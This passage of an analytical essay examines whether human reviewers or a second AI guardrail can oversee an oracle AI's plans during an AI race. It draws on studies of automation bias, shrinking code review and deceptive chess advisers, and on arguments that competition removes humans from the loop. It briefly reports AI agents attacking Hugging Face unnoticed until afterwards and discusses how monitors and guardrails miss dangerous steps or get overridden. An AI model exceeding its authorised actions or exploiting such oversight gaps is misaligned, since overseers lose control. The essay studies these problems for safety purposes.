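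Repeated attacks increase the risk of nuclear war. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of starting one and delays the rival by six months. Delaying the rival by three years would take six attacks, with a 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%, chance of war. If an oracle found targets that doubled the delay from each attack without making the attacks more provocative, three would be enough, and the chance of war would fall to about 14%. Someone would still have to decide whether that risk was better than letting the rival continue.

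## What human review is worth when plans must be carried out quickly

Defenders of oracles reply that an oracle cannot cut off a supplier or launch a missile itself, so somebody can always refuse to carry out its advice, including advice with a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. How much protection this gives depends on whether that person has time to understand the advice and will still refuse in the last weeks of a race.

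The company's reviewers could approve the whole plan before anyone acts, approve each step just before someone carries it out, or let the plan run and step in only when something looks wrong. Suppose the plan has 2,000 steps, such as purchases, legal filings and software changes, and a careful reviewer needs 30 minutes for each. Reviewing every step would take one person 1,000 hours, or about 25 working weeks, but the company's lead is only 17 weeks.

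| Arrangement | Hours of review | Time added to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the whole plan | 1,000 | Just under 3 weeks with nine reviewers |
| Approve each step | 1,000 | About 6 weeks, with reviewers on duty day and night |
| Step in when something looks wrong | 20, if 2% of steps raise an alarm | Very little, unless an alarm stops the work |

Nine people can read a finished plan in under three weeks by reading different parts at the same time. Approving each step is slower if every step depends on the previous step's result, because extra reviewers have nothing to read until that result arrives. Even with someone always on duty, 1,000 hours of waiting takes six weeks.

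More reviewers also make the plan harder to keep secret. Nine extra people add little risk at the leak rates Grimes estimated, but a reviewer independent enough to refuse the plan may also be willing to expose it. Showing each reviewer only a ninth of the steps would limit what they could expose, but steps that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. If the company divided the plan at random, only about 11% of the two million possible pairs of steps would go to the same reviewer.

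A reviewer can most easily refuse a plan before any of it has been carried out, but a plan approved in full becomes outdated as the rivals react to it. Reviewing each step avoids this by allowing closed-loop use, though she may then have to refuse at a bad moment. By the time she objects to step 1,400, for example, the company may have disabled one rival and alarmed the other two. Stopping there could be worse than finishing or never having started, so she will feel a lot of pressure to approve.

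If people step in only when something looks wrong, they depend on an alarm. If five of the 2,000 steps are dangerous and the alarm has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it will catch all five only about a third of the time. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI realised what its agents had done only after they had stopped. But approving each of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions, at 30 minutes per action, would have taken one person working full-time more than four years.

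### How well people judge AI advice

Reviewers also have to be right often enough to justify the delay. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together performed. The paper compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

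People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. With the same set-up, people classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

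The company's oracle is much better at planning than the staff, so the hotel reviews are the closer comparison. But these experiments mostly measured average performance, and the company wants reviewers mainly to prevent rare disasters. If starting a war is 100 times as bad as losing a chance to stop a rival, a reviewer who wrongly refuses 50 good plans for every war she prevents is still worth having. The experiments do not show whether people can recognise a rare terrible plan among many good ones.

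Studies of newer AI systems show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may change. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation.

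None of this is strong evidence about time pressure. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a survey experiment in 2022 that asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants saw each aircraft for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

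Participants changed their answers in 23% of these rounds, and did so more often when the task was harder. With AI advice, the estimated rate of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

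Military training might help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers about 40% less often. (The paper's tables and text give different rates, but both show this difference.) Describing the adviser as well tested made the cadets almost twice as likely to change an answer, but made almost no difference to the civilians. Even in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

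Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education in AI may explain the difference. But the cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52%. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did well in practice changed their answers less. The company's reviewers could learn a lot about AI without becoming better planners than the oracle.

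A very reliable oracle may make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 1,399 good steps has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

Rejecting advice can also be deadly. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

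### When work arrives faster than people can review it

The closest large body of evidence on approving each step comes from software. Developers submit changes as *pull requests*, which colleagues usually review before they are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

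The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically grew from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

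If the same happened with the company's 2,000-step plan, 640 steps would go ahead without human review and only 420 would receive a written comment. The software company was also under much less pressure, since it was trying to meet a productivity target rather than stop a catastrophe.

The drop in human review did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, and they studied only one company, where developers chose for themselves when to start using AI. The company also cannot undo an attack on a rival the way a developer can often undo a bad change to a program.

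People may examine AI's work quite carefully when they look at it, but they look at a smaller share of it. At the software company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

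Public code shows a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few very active people may have caused it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

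The company could save its reviewers' time by having them concentrate on steps it cannot undo. If there were 50 of these, spending eight hours on each would take 400 hours, or two and a half weeks for four people. The other 1,950 steps could go ahead unless something looked wrong. This is roughly the division of work that *AutoAnalysis* associates with better results. The staff would still have to identify those 50 steps, and would probably ask the oracle to help.

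### Advice from a much better chess player

Chess offers an inexpensive way to study people who receive advice from something far more capable than they are. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed training two kinds of chess oracle, one to help the player win and one to make her lose. The player would know the probability of getting each kind but not which one she had. She might choose a move first and then decide whether to replace it with the oracle's suggestion, which would show how much the advice influenced her.

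Suppose she wins 50% of her games without advice, 99% if she always obeys a friendly oracle, and 5% if she always obeys a hostile one. If p is the probability that the oracle is friendly, always obeying is better than ignoring it when

0.99p + 0.05(1 − p) > 0.5

which means that p must be above about 48%. If she had only a 10% chance of winning without advice and the other figures stayed the same, p would have to be only a little above 5%. Miller and colleagues similarly expected a player in a nearly hopeless position to follow an oracle that was probably hostile. Reviewers at a company that is about to lose its lead may reason in the same way, and approve plans they would have refused two months earlier.

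The company's oracle is honest, so its reviewers do not face a hostile one. But even a friendly chess oracle has to win the player's trust, and the best moves in some endgames look very strange to people. The oracle might need to suggest moves that are strong and also look strong. Similarly, a company whose reviewers approved only the plans they understood might have to accept weaker ones.

Miller and colleagues hoped that others would build their oracles. A few volunteers later tried a simpler experiment with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) described the first game, in which a human player faced the chess program Komodo with help from one honest adviser and two deceptive ones. A second game used the same setup with a different player and Komodo at a lower difficulty level.

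One of the deceptive advisers recalled suggesting a move that the player and both other advisers thought was terrible. He kept defending it because he thought an honest adviser would not have given in without a specific refutation. Stubbornness was therefore poor evidence of whether an adviser was honest. A commenter suspected that chess was a difficult test because advisers with plenty of time could play out the disputed moves. The company could not do that with a dispute about its rivals. A handful of games with human advisers is also far too little evidence to show how people would treat a superhuman adviser.

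### The reward for removing people

Even if review works well, a company that drops it will be faster. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would therefore favour AI agents over systems that leave every action to people. By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, the system cannot become more than twice as fast while that person remains. As the rest of the system improves, removing the person becomes more valuable.

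People may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where players may consult chess programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later they mostly chose between the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Suppose an AI agent needs five minutes for each of 2,000 steps. Working day and night, it would finish in about a week. A company that added 30 minutes of human review to every step would need seven weeks. If its rivals used agents without review, its directors would have a strong argument for dropping the review every time the company fell behind.

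Gwern also made the stronger claim that agents would be more intelligent as well as faster. An agent can choose what data to collect, what to compute and which experiments to run, so it may learn more from the same resources. It can also choose to do nothing but answer questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a system limited to answering them. If this is right, the advice from the company's oracle may be worse than the plans a rival's agent makes for itself.

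Critics dispute the claim about intelligence more than the one about speed. One critic replied that very large models trained to predict fixed data would do most of the hard thinking, with agents built around them. Gwern answered that language models learn to imitate agents from human text. He added that within weeks of OpenAI opening access to one in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line to make it act autonomously. Bengio's design aims to avoid this imitation, but it would not stop the company from connecting its oracle to a command line.

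Developments since 2016 have mostly supported Gwern on competition. AI companies are making their systems more agentic because customers want it and "it makes business sense", according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that any thinking tasks that still require people would become economic bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them. Late in the period that He and colleagues studied, the software company began to approve some pull requests automatically.

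Armed forces have kept people in charge of decisions but given them less time. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven, an American system that helps to identify targets, matched an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. Commanders can still refuse a target, but they receive thousands within a short period.

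The oracle's own advice could add to the pressure. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, the best plan for achieving a goal will use the available resources effectively, including the AI itself. If the company asks whether letting the AI carry out the steps directly would make its campaign more likely to succeed, an honest oracle may have to answer yes. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the change. The company's directors have reason to fear causing a disaster, but they also fear that their rivals might cause one.

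### A second Scientist AI as the reviewer

A machine could review the plan much faster. The guardrail in Bengio's design, a second instance of Scientist AI, could check each answer against a list of harms before anyone reads it. Even at ten seconds per check, it could review 2,000 steps in under six hours. Fatigue or pressure from an employer to move quickly would also not lead it to approve a step.

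But a second copy of the same model is not an independent reviewer. Suppose the oracle overlooks a serious danger in 1% of its plans. If a reviewer had the same error rate but its errors were unrelated to the oracle's, both would overlook the danger in only 0.01% of plans. An identical copy might overlook every danger that the oracle did. The company could use a different family of AI models as the reviewer, as Vaccaro and colleagues did to audit *AutoAnalysis*, but it would then need a second system that it trusted. They also warn that even models from different families may make similar errors.

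We can reasonably infer from the design that the guardrail might withhold a plan to stop rivals by force, since such a plan is meant to cause harm. Suppose the list of harms includes a destructive attack on another company's computers, and the oracle's plan raises the probability of such an attack from 1% to 90%. The log-odds then rise by about 6.8, far above any limit that designers are likely to choose.

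The same plan might lower the probability of another listed harm, a rogue agent killing millions of people, from 20% to 12%, a fall of about 0.6 in log-odds. A guardrail that checks each harm separately would still withhold the plan because of the attack. The designers could list only the gravest harms, but the guardrail might then release plans for sabotage and theft as long as these did not make a catastrophe more likely. They could also let a reduction in one harm offset an increase in another, but somebody would have to decide how many destroyed data centres an eight-percentage-point reduction in the risk of mass death would justify.

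The guardrail will not restrain the directors much if they can override it whenever they disagree with it, since they are the people asking for the plan. If nobody can override it, the company will be unable to use the oracle to stop its rivals by force. It could still ask for terms that a rival would accept, or for better ways to verify an agreement, because those answers would probably pass the guardrail. Many people would be happy with that limit, but a company that expects its nearest rival to cause a catastrophe within weeks might try to remove the guardrail.

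A court or an international panel would have more right to decide than the directors. But its members would need time to understand the plan, so an override would bring back the 1,000 hours of review that the guardrail had saved. They might rely on a summary from the oracle, but as Gwern notes, citing Stuart Armstrong, a summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people. The guardrail could help by listing the steps that contributed most to its estimate of harm. If there were 40 of them, nine people could read them all together in two days, then question the oracle about the rest of the plan.

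The company would also need to choose the members of such a panel before it has a plan to submit. If the directors choose them after a refusal, with three weeks of their lead remaining, they will be tempted to pick people who have already told them the rivals must be stopped.
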